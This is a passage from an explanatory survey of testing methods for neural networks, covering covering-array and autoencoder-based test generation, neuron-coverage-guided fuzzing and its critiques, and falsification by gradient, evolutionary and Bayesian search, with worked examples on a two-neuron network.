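| TaxiNet (runway images) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rarer images produced more disagreements on four of the five datasets, but the increase was large only for MNIST. The exception, Udacity, also had the weakest autoencoder. Only 27 per cent of the real Udacity test images had a generated image close to them, compared with 90 per cent for TaxiNet, so the learned description probably leaves out much of what varies in the driving images.

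Even the images from the typical region differ from real ones. The two MNIST models have error rates of 0.95 and 1.47 per cent on the real test set. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2.4 per cent of real test images, but they disagreed on 5.2 per cent of the generated images. One possible reason is that a covering array includes unusual combinations far more often than they occur in practice. Another is that some generated digits are too unclear to have a correct label, in which case a disagreement is not a failure.

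The researchers checked the tool's images by eye and with statistical measures, and found them as realistic as random images from the same autoencoder. But they measured this only in the typical region. They expect images too far outside it to stop resembling the training data, and they leave finding that limit to future work.

### Comparisons with other generators

Random sampling from the same autoencoder is the simplest alternative. In the typical region, it also covered every three-way combination of the MNIST variables, but it took about 100,000 images and 137 seconds, while CIT4DNN took 14,600 images and 15 seconds. For the rare shells, random sampling generated 1.5 billion images in an hour, but only 158,000 fell in the shells, and they covered 88 per cent of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. CIT4DNN reaches full coverage by design, and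 the comparison doesn't measure failures, so it shows only that CIT4DNN needs far fewer images and much less time.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* describes SINVAD, which searches an autoencoder's latent space for inputs that serve a chosen purpose, such as finding the boundary between two classes. In the typical region, SINVAD found 842 failures on MNIST in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671 with one pass through its array. A second pass with swapped columns raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339, and generating those tests took only 50 seconds. In a rare region, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many failures as SINVAD on each of three datasets. SINVAD cannot target that region, so a large gap was to be expected.

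CIT4DNN uses a learned description of the input space, while DeepHyperion-CS varies digits along features that people have identified, such as slant and brightness. Dola and colleagues scored both tools by how many combinations of these human-identified features appeared in their images. With typical and rare images together, CIT4DNN scored higher after less than two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did after an hour, even though CIT4DNN was not given the features.

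*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, and that rare inputs may not expose any. The Udacity result supports this. But because CIT4DNN chooses inputs independently of the model, one test set can be used for every model trained for the task, including later versions.

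### Factors nobody listed

Dola and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both common. A pairwise suite would have included the combination if vehicle colour and sky brightness were among its factors, but someone would have had to think of listing them. The main objection to testing from a description is that even full coverage extends only to the listed factors, so raising t does not help.

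A learned description partly answers the objection, since the autoencoder may pick up variation that no expert would have named. Speth, Jasper and colleagues apply this approach to components of self-driving cars, such as traffic sign classifiers, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They recommend it as a complement to expert-driven testing, to find defects that experts might miss. Their evidence is that it detected faults they had put into a model themselves, which is easier than finding unknown faults.

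An autoencoder can learn only the variation in its training data. If it is trained on squares, ellipses and hearts, nothing in that training would lead it to assign a latent value to triangles. Input distribution coverage also removes unfamiliar images in its first step. *TEASMA* (2023) counts this as an advantage because meaningless images then cannot inflate the score. But the detector used in this step may also discard a photograph of a real object that the training data happened to lack, which is the kind of input the objection concerns.

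Engineers can also extend the list from recorded driving. Searches of driving logs, such as the one at Waymo, and collections such as *CODA* contain objects and situations that no one had listed, and engineers can add each as a new factor or value. This method finds only things that some car has already encountered.

Finally, a manufacturer can narrow the range of conditions it claims the system can handle. A system approved only for dry motorways in daylight needs no tests in snow and has a shorter list of factors. The restriction helps only with conditions that someone thought to exclude, and it would not have excluded the white trailer, which could appear on any motorway on a sunny day.

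## Guiding test generation by neuron coverage

Coverage-guided testing records how the neurons of the model under test respond to each input and favours new inputs that produce responses the earlier tests did not. Covering arrays and learned descriptions of the input space do not use information from inside the model.

The idea comes from ordinary software testing with fuzzers, programs that randomly change existing inputs and run another program on the results. Most random changes reveal nothing new, so a coverage-guided fuzzer also records which statements each run executes. When an altered input reaches a new statement, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) describe how researchers adapted this method to neural networks by treating an activated neuron like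 an executed statement. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on the approach, the earliest from 2017, in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They explain that the approach assumes tests that exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

### The fuzzing loop

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, test image classifiers with a typical version of the loop:

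1. Put images that the classifier labels correctly into a queue. These are the seeds.
2. Choose an image from the queue.
3. Alter it, for example by changing the brightness or adding fog or motion blur.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the outputs of its neurons.
5. Apply the oracle, which requires the same label as before. If the label has changed, save the image as a failure and keep it out of the queue.
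6. If the label is still right, compare the neuron outputs with the coverage record. Add the image to the queue if it increases coverage, and discard it if it doesn't.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty or after a fixed number of rounds (15,000 in their experiments).

The oracle is a metamorphic relation, so it raises a false alarm whenever an alteration makes the image unreadable. Coverage is used only to choose which harmlessly altered images stay in the queue for another round of changes, not to judge whether an output is wrong. Changes can build up in the images that stay, so a photograph might become darker in one round, foggy in a later one and blurred after that.

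### What counts as new behaviour

The oldest criterion is neuron coverage. For a given test set and threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an example with six neurons in which the same outputs give 67 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75.

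Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.1 and an output of 50 alike if both exceed the threshold. A 2018 project called DeepGauge introduced finer criteria. They start from the lowest and highest output that each neuron produces on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

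Boundary coverage looks outside the training range instead:

boundary coverage = (neurons driven above their range + neurons driven below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

All three criteria treat each neuron separately. Surprise adequacy compares the outputs of a whole layer with those that the training data produced. Write a(x) for the list of outputs in the chosen layer on input x. The likelihood-based version is

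surprise(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) is the average of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the training inputs xᵢ

K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two lists are close together, so f(x) is high if x resembles many training inputs. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.7, and a density of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A distance-based version of surprise finds the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as x. It divides the distance from x to this neighbour by the distance from the neighbour to the nearest training input of any other class. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A high score means that x is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes.

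Surprise adequacy scores single inputs. To score a test set, testers choose an upper limit U, divide the scores from 0 to U into k buckets, and calculate

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test's score) / k

Two related criteria need less computation than the distance-based one. Mahalanobis surprise measures an input's distance from the average of its predicted class, adjusted for how widely that class varies in each direction. Latent space class dispersion (LSCD) uses the unadjusted distance from the class average.

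When Vekariya and colleagues use any of these scores in the fuzzing loop, they keep an altered image if it scores higher than the image it came from. This steers the search away from the training data rather than toward filling empty buckets.

### Full coverage of the two-neuron network

Suppose a tester runs the two-neuron network on the single input (0.5, 0). Both sums are 0.5, so both neurons are active and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is 100 per cent. The output y is 1, so the test does not reveal that the property "y is at most 1.999" is false.

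The fuzzing loop would also stop making progress. Suppose each round changes x1 and x2 by at most 0.1. No altered input can activate a new neuron, so the loop discards them all and starts every round from (0.5, 0). It therefore never tries an x1 above 0.6, but every counterexample has x1 above 0.999.

Finer sections help the search. If the training data fill the square, each neuron's outputs range from 0 to 2, so dividing that range into 20 sections makes each one 0.1 wide. The input (0.6, 0) now reaches a new section for each neuron, so the loop keeps it. Later rounds can then move on to (0.7, 0) and eventually to the edge where x1 = 1 and y = 2.

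Full coverage still doesn't guarantee a counterexample. With four sections per neuron, the six inputs (0.3, ±0.3), (0.6, ±0.6) and (0.8, ±0.8) reach all eight sections, but the largest y among them is 1.6. The top section contains only counterexamples when there are more than 2,000 sections per neuron, and experimenters usually choose 1,000 or 1,500. Each test reaches one section per neuron, so covering more than 2,000 would take at least 2,001 tests, while random sampling takes about 4,000 on average to find a counterexample. Even then, full coverage could miss a thin strip of failures around x1 = 0.6, as could testing at the extremes.

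Boundary coverage has the opposite problem here. It is 0 per cent even for a test set that includes the counterexample (1, 0), because no input in the square gives a neuron a value outside the range from 0 to 2.

### DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It changes an image both to make several networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The disagreement serves as the oracle, as in any differential test. According to Yan and colleagues, the tool can change all pixel values by the same amount, add one black rectangle or add several small ones. Its developers then retrained the networks on a mix of generated and ordinary images to improve their accuracy. They applied the tool to networks for handwritten digits, photographs and steering.

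DeepXplore searches for disagreement between models and for higher neuron coverage at the same time, so the failures it finds reveal little about the effect of coverage alone. A search for disagreement alone would also find some failures. *DeepTest*, the steering study, has a similar problem because its rain and fog filters can cause errors whether or not they activate a new neuron.

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter brought in the queue and the loop. They differ in how they choose the next image. TensorFuzz picks at random from a pool of six, made up of the five newest images in the queue and one drawn from the whole queue. DeepHunter favours images it has altered less often. An image that it has already altered g times has the selection probability

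P = 1 − g/γ, but never less than a fixed minimum

For example, with γ = 10 and a minimum of 0.1, an image's probability of being selected starts at 1, falls to 0.7 after three alterations and stays at 0.1 from the ninth on. DeepHunter also discards an altered image if it differs too much from the original.

Neither rule divides the search evenly among the original seeds. DeepHunter counts alterations separately for each image in the queue, so a seed with many descendants can still take up much of the search.

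### Coverage and the share of failures

Early studies often supported a new criterion by adding adversarial images (images altered on purpose to fool a network) to a test set and showing that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that this also made the test set larger. On one network, 5,000 ordinary images of small objects reached 58.5 per cent k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

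They then held the size fixed. For nine pairings of a network with a dataset, they built sets of 1,000 inputs with random proportions of ordinary and adversarial ones, 500 sets for each type of attack. If coverage measures the power to reveal failures, sets with more adversarial inputs should score higher. Some of the correlations were:

| Network and attack | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
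|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits, C&W | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, small objects in 10 classes, C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, small objects in 100 classes, C&W | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| ResNet-50, large photographs, C&W | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Chauffeur, steering, blocked patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

The C&W attack looks for a small change to an input that will fool the network. Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one and a negative correlation in 13. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five of the nine pairings, but it failed on the harder image datasets.

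Its success also depended on U, the upper limit for scores, and there was no established way to choose U. The researchers had set it to the highest score in the data. When they lowered it to exclude the top 10 per cent of scores, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for the digit network under C&W and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. Many of the adversarial images probably had scores above the new limit and so no longer filled any bucket.

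On test sets made only of ordinary inputs, with no adversarial images, no coverage criterion reached even a moderate correlation with the share of errors. Chen and colleagues point out that accurate networks make few errors on ordinary inputs, so the share of errors that coverage was supposed to predict hardly differed between the sets.

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked what happens when a generator tries to increase coverage. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards more even activity across each layer, which causes inactive neurons to switch on. With different weights for this term and different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, more than 200,000 images in all. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three qualities:

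| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, by automatic measures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some of the loss in the first row was to be expected, because requiring an attack to spread activity evenly adds a second goal that may conflict with the first. The experiment is therefore better evidence against maximising coverage than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues make much the same distinction. They don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective.

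Yan and colleagues found that coverage-guided methods usually make larger and more visible changes to an image than gradient-based attacks do. When they retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided method, the networks resisted that method but not gradient-based attacks. Networks trained against gradient-based attacks did not resist the coverage-guided methods.

The early tools found many failures even though coverage is a poor guide. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes their success mainly to the search for adversarial inputs that accompanied the use of coverage. Adversarial inputs occur throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, so a search for them will succeed with or without high coverage.

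The analogy with software may also be weaker than it appears. Yan and colleagues note that executing a new statement exercises a distinct part of a program's function, but activating a new neuron may not. A network's behavior may depend on the pattern of outputs across a whole layer.

### The dispute over neural coverage

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called neural coverage (NLC) that measures such patterns. For each pair of neurons in a layer, it takes the covariance, which shows how strongly their outputs vary together over the test set. For a layer with m neurons,

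NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs) / m²

NLC also pairs each neuron with itself, which contributes the neuron's variance, and sums the results over all layers. It needs no threshold or sections, and it outperformed earlier criteria in the original paper's experiments.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose one neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

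Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found gaps of up to 10.4 per cent between the highest and lowest scores for the same images. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, so the other layers have little effect on the score. And because NLC has no maximum, testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

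In the same critique, Kim and colleagues partly defend coverage, arguing that it differs from the power to reveal failures. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug usually covers far less of the program than a full suite that exposes none, and both are useful. A set of only adversarial images may find many failures but leave everyday inputs untested. On this view, coverage can still be useful even if it correlates weakly with the share of adversarial images.

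This answers part of the case against coverage, but its supporters still need to show that it predicts something engineers care about. Kim and colleagues suggest testing coverage on real faults introduced by developers, or on networks with deliberately inserted faults. They note that no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

They also accept that NLC could help guide a test generator, apart from the problem of falling scores. A generator only needs a signal that leads it to useful inputs, even if that signal doesn't measure the quality of a finished test set.

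### Comparing 84 fuzzing configurations

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria in this guiding role. They combined each with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, which gives 84 configurations. All of them ran for up to 15,000 rounds on the same desktop computer. The criteria differed enormously in cost:

| Criterion guiding the search | Mean running time per dataset |
|---|---|
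| LSCD | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 18 hours 35 minutes |
| k-multisection coverage | 52 hours 29 minutes |

The gap in running time widens with the size of the network. On the small digit network, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and LSCD took 112 minutes. On the largest network, which sorts photographs into 100 classes, neuron coverage took 40 hours and k-multisection coverage took six and a half days, while LSCD took 126 minutes. LSCD computes only one distance per image, whereas k-multisection coverage checks 1,500 sections for every neuron.

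The results of the searches differed much less. Vekariya and colleagues measured several kinds of coverage on the failures from each search, and the scores were mostly close regardless of which criterion guided the search. They conclude that testers should choose one of the three criteria that need little computation, since those that need more bring no clear benefit.

On a less favourable reading, the figures also suggest that the choice of guiding metric had little influence on where the search went. A search guided by neuron coverage should produce high neuron coverage, but on all four datasets it produced the lowest or second-lowest of the seven searches. On the 100-class dataset, the search guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8 per cent k-multisection coverage, less than the 79.8 per cent reached by the search guided by LSCD.

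The comparison doesn't include a fuzzer without coverage guidance, so it can't show whether guidance helps at all. Such a fuzzer could keep altered images at random and apply the same filters. It would probably be faster than any of the seven because it would skip the coverage calculation. Without that baseline, the similar results are equally consistent with all seven criteria being useful and with none of them making a difference.

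The choice of seeds mattered more. Vekariya and colleagues found that 7 per cent of the original seeds led to at least one failure with TensorFuzz's selection rule, and 65 per cent with DeepHunter's. Their own rule, Equalized Sampling, reached 78 per cent. It skips an original seed once the fuzzer has altered it or its descendants about 100 times. On street-view house numbers, however, it barely beat DeepHunter's rule, with 48.8 per cent against 48.1. That dataset had 24,166 seeds and the fuzzer ran only 15,000 rounds, so if each round takes one seed, no rule could have used more than about 62 per cent of them.

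### Retraining on the failures

The searches produced about 1.5 million failures. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each classifier on the failures found with one criterion, then tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these held-out images rose from 2.8 to 80.4 per cent. The choice of criterion for the training images made little difference.

The original classifier scored close to zero because the researchers collected only images it had misclassified. Any model would score this low on a collection of its own failures, even if such inputs were rare in use. The gain does show that the retrained classifiers learned to handle most of these images, and that what they learned from one criterion's failures carried over to another's.

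It is unclear how far the gain carries over beyond that, because the training and held-out images are closely related. All the searches started from the same photographs and used the same alterations, so a classifier could train on a foggy copy of a traffic sign and then be tested on a blurred copy of the same sign. To test the classifier on new scenes, the researchers would have to divide the original photographs into two groups before fuzzing and keep images derived from one group out of training. To test it on new kinds of change, they would have to hold back some of the alterations. There is reason to expect a smaller gain there, because Yan and colleagues earlier found that retraining protected networks only against the method that generated the new images.

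The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain is due to coverage. Developers often add altered copies of images to their training data without any fuzzing, and a classifier trained on randomly chosen copies with the same filters might improve just as much. The closest available comparison is between the seed rules. On the 100-class dataset, the gain was 84 points with Equalized Sampling, about 77 with DeepHunter's rule and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Variety in the original photographs evidently helps, however much or little the coverage criterion contributes.

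Retraining can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. With TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on the original test set of the 100-class dataset fell by 43 points. With Equalized Sampling, the average change over the four datasets was close to zero, and the 100-class classifier improved by more than 3 points. But the original test set is not independent either, because the seeds were the images in it that the classifier had labelled correctly. Training on altered copies of the seeds, with the right labels, helps the classifier keep getting the originals right and may hide losses that would appear on new photographs. This effect cannot fully explain the improvement on the 100-class dataset, which must come from images that the classifier had previously got wrong and that were therefore never seeds.

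A small drop in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. The traffic sign classifier started at 99.69 per cent accuracy and lost between 2 and 3.1 percentage points, depending on the criterion. Its error rate on ordinary signs therefore rose from 0.3 per cent to between 2.3 and 3.4 per cent, at least seven times the original rate.

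## Searching directly for failures

Coverage is only a proxy for finding failures. A more direct method, called falsification, is to score each input by how close the model comes to violating the property, then search for inputs with higher scores. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

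### Turning a property into a score

For the property "y is at most 1.999", a suitable search score is y − 1.999. At (0.5, 0), where y is 1, the score is −0.999. Any input with a positive score is a counterexample.

When a counterexample has to meet several conditions at once, the search score is the smallest of the individual margins. In the aircraft example, "clear of conflict" must score no higher than any of the other four pieces of advice. Suppose the network gives 3 to "clear of conflict" and 5, 4, 2 and 6 to the rest. Subtracting 3 leaves margins of 2, 1, −1 and 3, so the search score is −1, and the search must raise it by at least 1 to find a counterexample. Local robustness uses the largest margin instead, because a counterexample needs only one rival class to score at least as high as the original.

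The same approach works for other properties. *SOCRATES* (2020) describes a platform that builds the search score from a formula for the property. In one example, about fairness, the search changes only the sensitive features of a record and looks for a change in the label.

A search score that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would do little to guide the search, because almost every input would get the same value.

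### Projected gradient descent

If the tester can compute gradients, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α ∇S(xₜ))

Here S is the search score, ∇S is its gradient and α sets the step size. Π is the projection, which moves an input that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. When the region is a box, Π simply cuts off each value at its limit. (The update climbs, but researchers often write the score as a loss to reduce, hence "descent".)

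On the two-neuron network, a search that starts at (0.5, 0) with α = 0.125 needs two steps:

| Step | x1 | x2 | Gradient | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2.0 |

The last row is a counterexample to the claim "y is at most 1.999". Coverage guidance stalled at the same starting point because both neurons were already active, but the gradient still gives a direction in which to change the input.

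A search from (0.2, −0.9) needs the projection Π. The gradient there is (1, −1), so the first step leads to (0.325, −1.025), outside the square, and Π moves it to (0.325, −1). The search then follows the lower edge and reaches (1, −1), where y is also 2, on the seventh step.

Many tools use only the sign of each entry in the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇S(xₜ)))

Every input with a non-zero gradient then moves by α, however small its gradient is. With α = 0.25, this version takes the same two steps from (0.5, 0). A single step is the fast gradient sign method, the quick attack that Goodfellow and Papernot warned against relying on.

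One step size may not suit every input variable. An aircraft query might allow distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and angles within 3 degrees of straight ahead. A step of 5 would cover most of the angle range but very little of the distance range. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) sets each step to a fixed fraction of the variable's permitted range. With a fraction of 0.1, the steps would be 30 feet and 0.6 degrees.

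Their tool also adds two fixed layers to the network, one to apply the projection and one to check the property, so a graphics processor can work on many properties at once. On six image classifiers with more than 400 robustness properties, it ran up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a version that handled one input at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. The researchers count every violating input, and several inputs can refute the same property, so the number of refuted properties may not have risen as much.

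Some verifiers run PGD before they attempt a proof because it needs little computation. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 verification contest, does this.

### Flat regions and restarts

At (−0.5, 0), both sums in the two-neuron network are −0.5, so both neurons are off and the gradient is (0, 0). A search that starts there never moves. The same happens wherever x1 is below −|x2|, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square.

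The standard remedy is to restart PGD from random points. From the other three quarters of the square, PGD with a small step size always reaches y = 2. The chance that a random start fails is therefore 1 in 4. The chance that five starts all fail is about 1 in 1,000, and for ten it is about 1 in a million.

This calculation requires knowing how much of the square is flat, which nobody knows for a large network. Large networks also have local peaks, where every small step lowers the search score even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. If counterexamples surround only one narrow peak, thousands of restarts may all end on other peaks.

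If ten searches for a violation of the false property "y is at most 1.999" all started in the flat triangle, they would find none. Searches for a violation of the true property "y is at most 2.5" would also find none. Failing to find a violation therefore doesn't prove that a property holds, however many steps the search took.

### A defence that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation is the best-known example of a defence that looked robust only because the search for failures was weak. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015 to protect models from adversarial images. On one network, it reduced an existing attack's success rate from about 95 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

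A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. In defensive distillation, the developer divides the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, during training and removes the division before deployment. The deployed network therefore passes much larger scores to softmax than an ordinarily trained network would.

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 5 during training with T = 100. The margin in deployment is then 500. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks roughly like e^(−margin), so it is about 10^(−217), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient stalls, as PGD does at (−0.5, 0), even if a misclassified image is very close.

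In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner searched the same kind of network using a score based on the differences between the raw class scores, before softmax. The gradient of this score did not vanish, and their attacks, including the C&W attack used in the coverage experiments, succeeded on every image they tried. The defence had stopped one search method from finding the failures but had not removed them.

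In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. A claim of robustness based on testing is therefore only as good as the strongest search anyone has tried, and that search has to be designed for the particular defence.

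### Evolutionary search

Search methods that use only outputs are unaffected by missing gradients. They also work on models that the tester can run but not inspect. Evolutionary search is one such method:

1. Start with a population of inputs.
2. Run the model on each and calculate its search score.
3. Keep the inputs with the best scores.
4. Make new inputs by changing these at random or combining parts of two of them.
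5. Repeat from step 2.

At (−0.5, 0), random changes of up to 0.1 in each coordinate would never raise y above zero. With changes of up to 0.5, about one in four would, and selection could then carry the search towards the edge where x1 = 1. Larger changes help the search leave flat regions but make it less precise near a peak, so some algorithms, such as CMA-ES, adjust the size as they run. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) lists CMA-ES among the methods researchers have used for falsification, along with simulated annealing and ant-colony optimisation.

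Each new input requires another run of the model, which is quick for a small classifier but can take a minute in a driving simulator. Evolutionary search also becomes less efficient as inputs get larger, because most random changes to thousands of pixels don't bring the search closer to a failure.

### Even sampling followed by local search

Random points leave gaps and form clusters. A low-discrepancy sequence is a list of points chosen to avoid this. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017) defines the discrepancy of a box within the input space as the difference between its share of the points and its share of the volume. If a box takes up 10 per cent of the space but contains 14 per cent of the points, its discrepancy is 4 percentage points. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) adds that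 testers can stop such a sequence at any time and still have an even spread, so they don't have to decide in advance how fine a grid to use.

Sampling inputs evenly suits a tester who has no idea where the failures are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends it as a fallback when the hardest tasks reveal no failures. If a set of tests all pass, the next test should be far from them.

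SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, combines even sampling with local search. It starts with points from the low-discrepancy Sobol sequence. For the two-neuron network, the first four are (−1, −1), (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Three of them give y = 0, but (0.5, −0.5) gives y = 1, which makes it a good starting point for a local search that climbs to y = 2.

If none of the sampled points is a counterexample, SobolBox refines the most promising regions in three ways:

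- Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points towards the best inputs that each point and the whole group have found.
- L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser for boxes, climbs from the best candidates.
- Sign-OPT looks for counterexamples close to the resulting peaks.

SobolBox can also report that a property holds, which it does when no value between the lowest and highest outputs it has found would violate the property. Ladner and colleagues note that this answer is unsound. For example, if the search had found no y above 1.6, it would have reported that "y is at most 1.999" holds.

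Das's earlier tool worked in much the same way, with a different sampling method. Das (2025) tested it in *BoxRL-NNV* on 50 combinations of an aircraft network and a property. In just over five minutes on an ordinary processor, it found 15 violations, left 15 cases undecided and reported that the property held in the other 20. An engineer can check the violations by running the network on the inputs the tool found, but the 20 reports that the property held are only well-informed guesses.

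The scoring rules of the verification contest discourage such guesses. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. SobolBox came 12th of 13 tools in 2026, though it entered only 11 benchmarks. It also does not handle inputs with more than 21,201 dimensions, which excludes full-size photographs.

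### Bayesian optimisation

When each run is expensive, it is worth spending more effort on choosing the next input. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, a model that needs little computation, to the results so far. For each untried input, the surrogate predicts a result μ and an uncertainty σ. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* uses this method to find images on which a network gives a low score. It picks the next image with the lower confidence bound:

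choose the x with the smallest μ(x) − κσ(x)

The number κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose κ = 2, and the surrogate predicts 0.6 for one candidate with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.8 for another with an uncertainty of 0.2. The bounds are 0.5 and 0.4, so the tester runs the second candidate. Its predicted result is further from failure, but the prediction is more uncertain.

A poor surrogate can steer the search away from failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that trains the surrogate in advance and corrects it as real results arrive. The paper reports that this method finds failures more efficiently, but that a poor initial surrogate may slow the correction in very complex systems.

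### Searching for different failures

A search for the highest score tends to return the same failure repeatedly. Ten climbs on the two-neuron network might all end near (1, 0), even though the whole right-hand edge of the square violates "y is at most 1.999". To learn where a model stops working, engineers need a search that rewards variety.

DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella introduced in 2020, uses evolutionary search to find the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour. Each member of the population is a pair of similar inputs. Ideally, the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. On the two-neuron network, (0.999, 0) and (1, 0) form such a pair, with y = 1.998 and y = 2.

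DeepJanus rewards a pair of inputs for being close together, for lying on or near the boundary, and for differing from the pairs already in an archive. Once (0.999, 0) and (1, 0) are in the archive, the pair (0.999, −0.5) and (1, −0.5) scores higher than another pair near x2 = 0, so the archived pairs gradually spread along the boundary. Riccio and Tonella used the tool on a digit classifier and on a network that steers a simulated car. DeepJanus changes the curves that make up a digit or a road instead of individual pixels, so the results are more likely to look like digits and roads.

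DeepHyperion, introduced in 2021 by Tahereh Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, organises the search around a map. The tester chooses features that people can understand, such as the boldness and slant of a digit, and divides each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and each cell holds the input in it that has come closest to making the model fail. The search repeats four steps:

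1. Choose an input from an occupied cell and change it.
2. Measure the features of the new input to find its cell.
3. Run the model and calculate how close it came to failing.
4. Store the new input if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the input already there.

The search keeps an input that reaches an empty cell even when its score is low, so it continues to spread across the map. For the two-neuron network, using x1 and x2 as the features and dividing each into four intervals gives a map of 16 cells. A thorough search would find counterexamples only in the four cells where x1 is at least 0.5. An engineer could see from the map that failures require a high x1 and can occur at any x2.

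A map for a real model is harder to interpret. A cell with no failure may be safe, or the search may not have found a failure there yet. An empty cell may represent a combination of features that no valid input can have. The map also shows only the features the tester chose, which is the main weakness of covering arrays too.

### Adaptive stress testing

For a system that acts over time, a failure usually results from a sequence of events. A tester who controls the other traffic in a simulator can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

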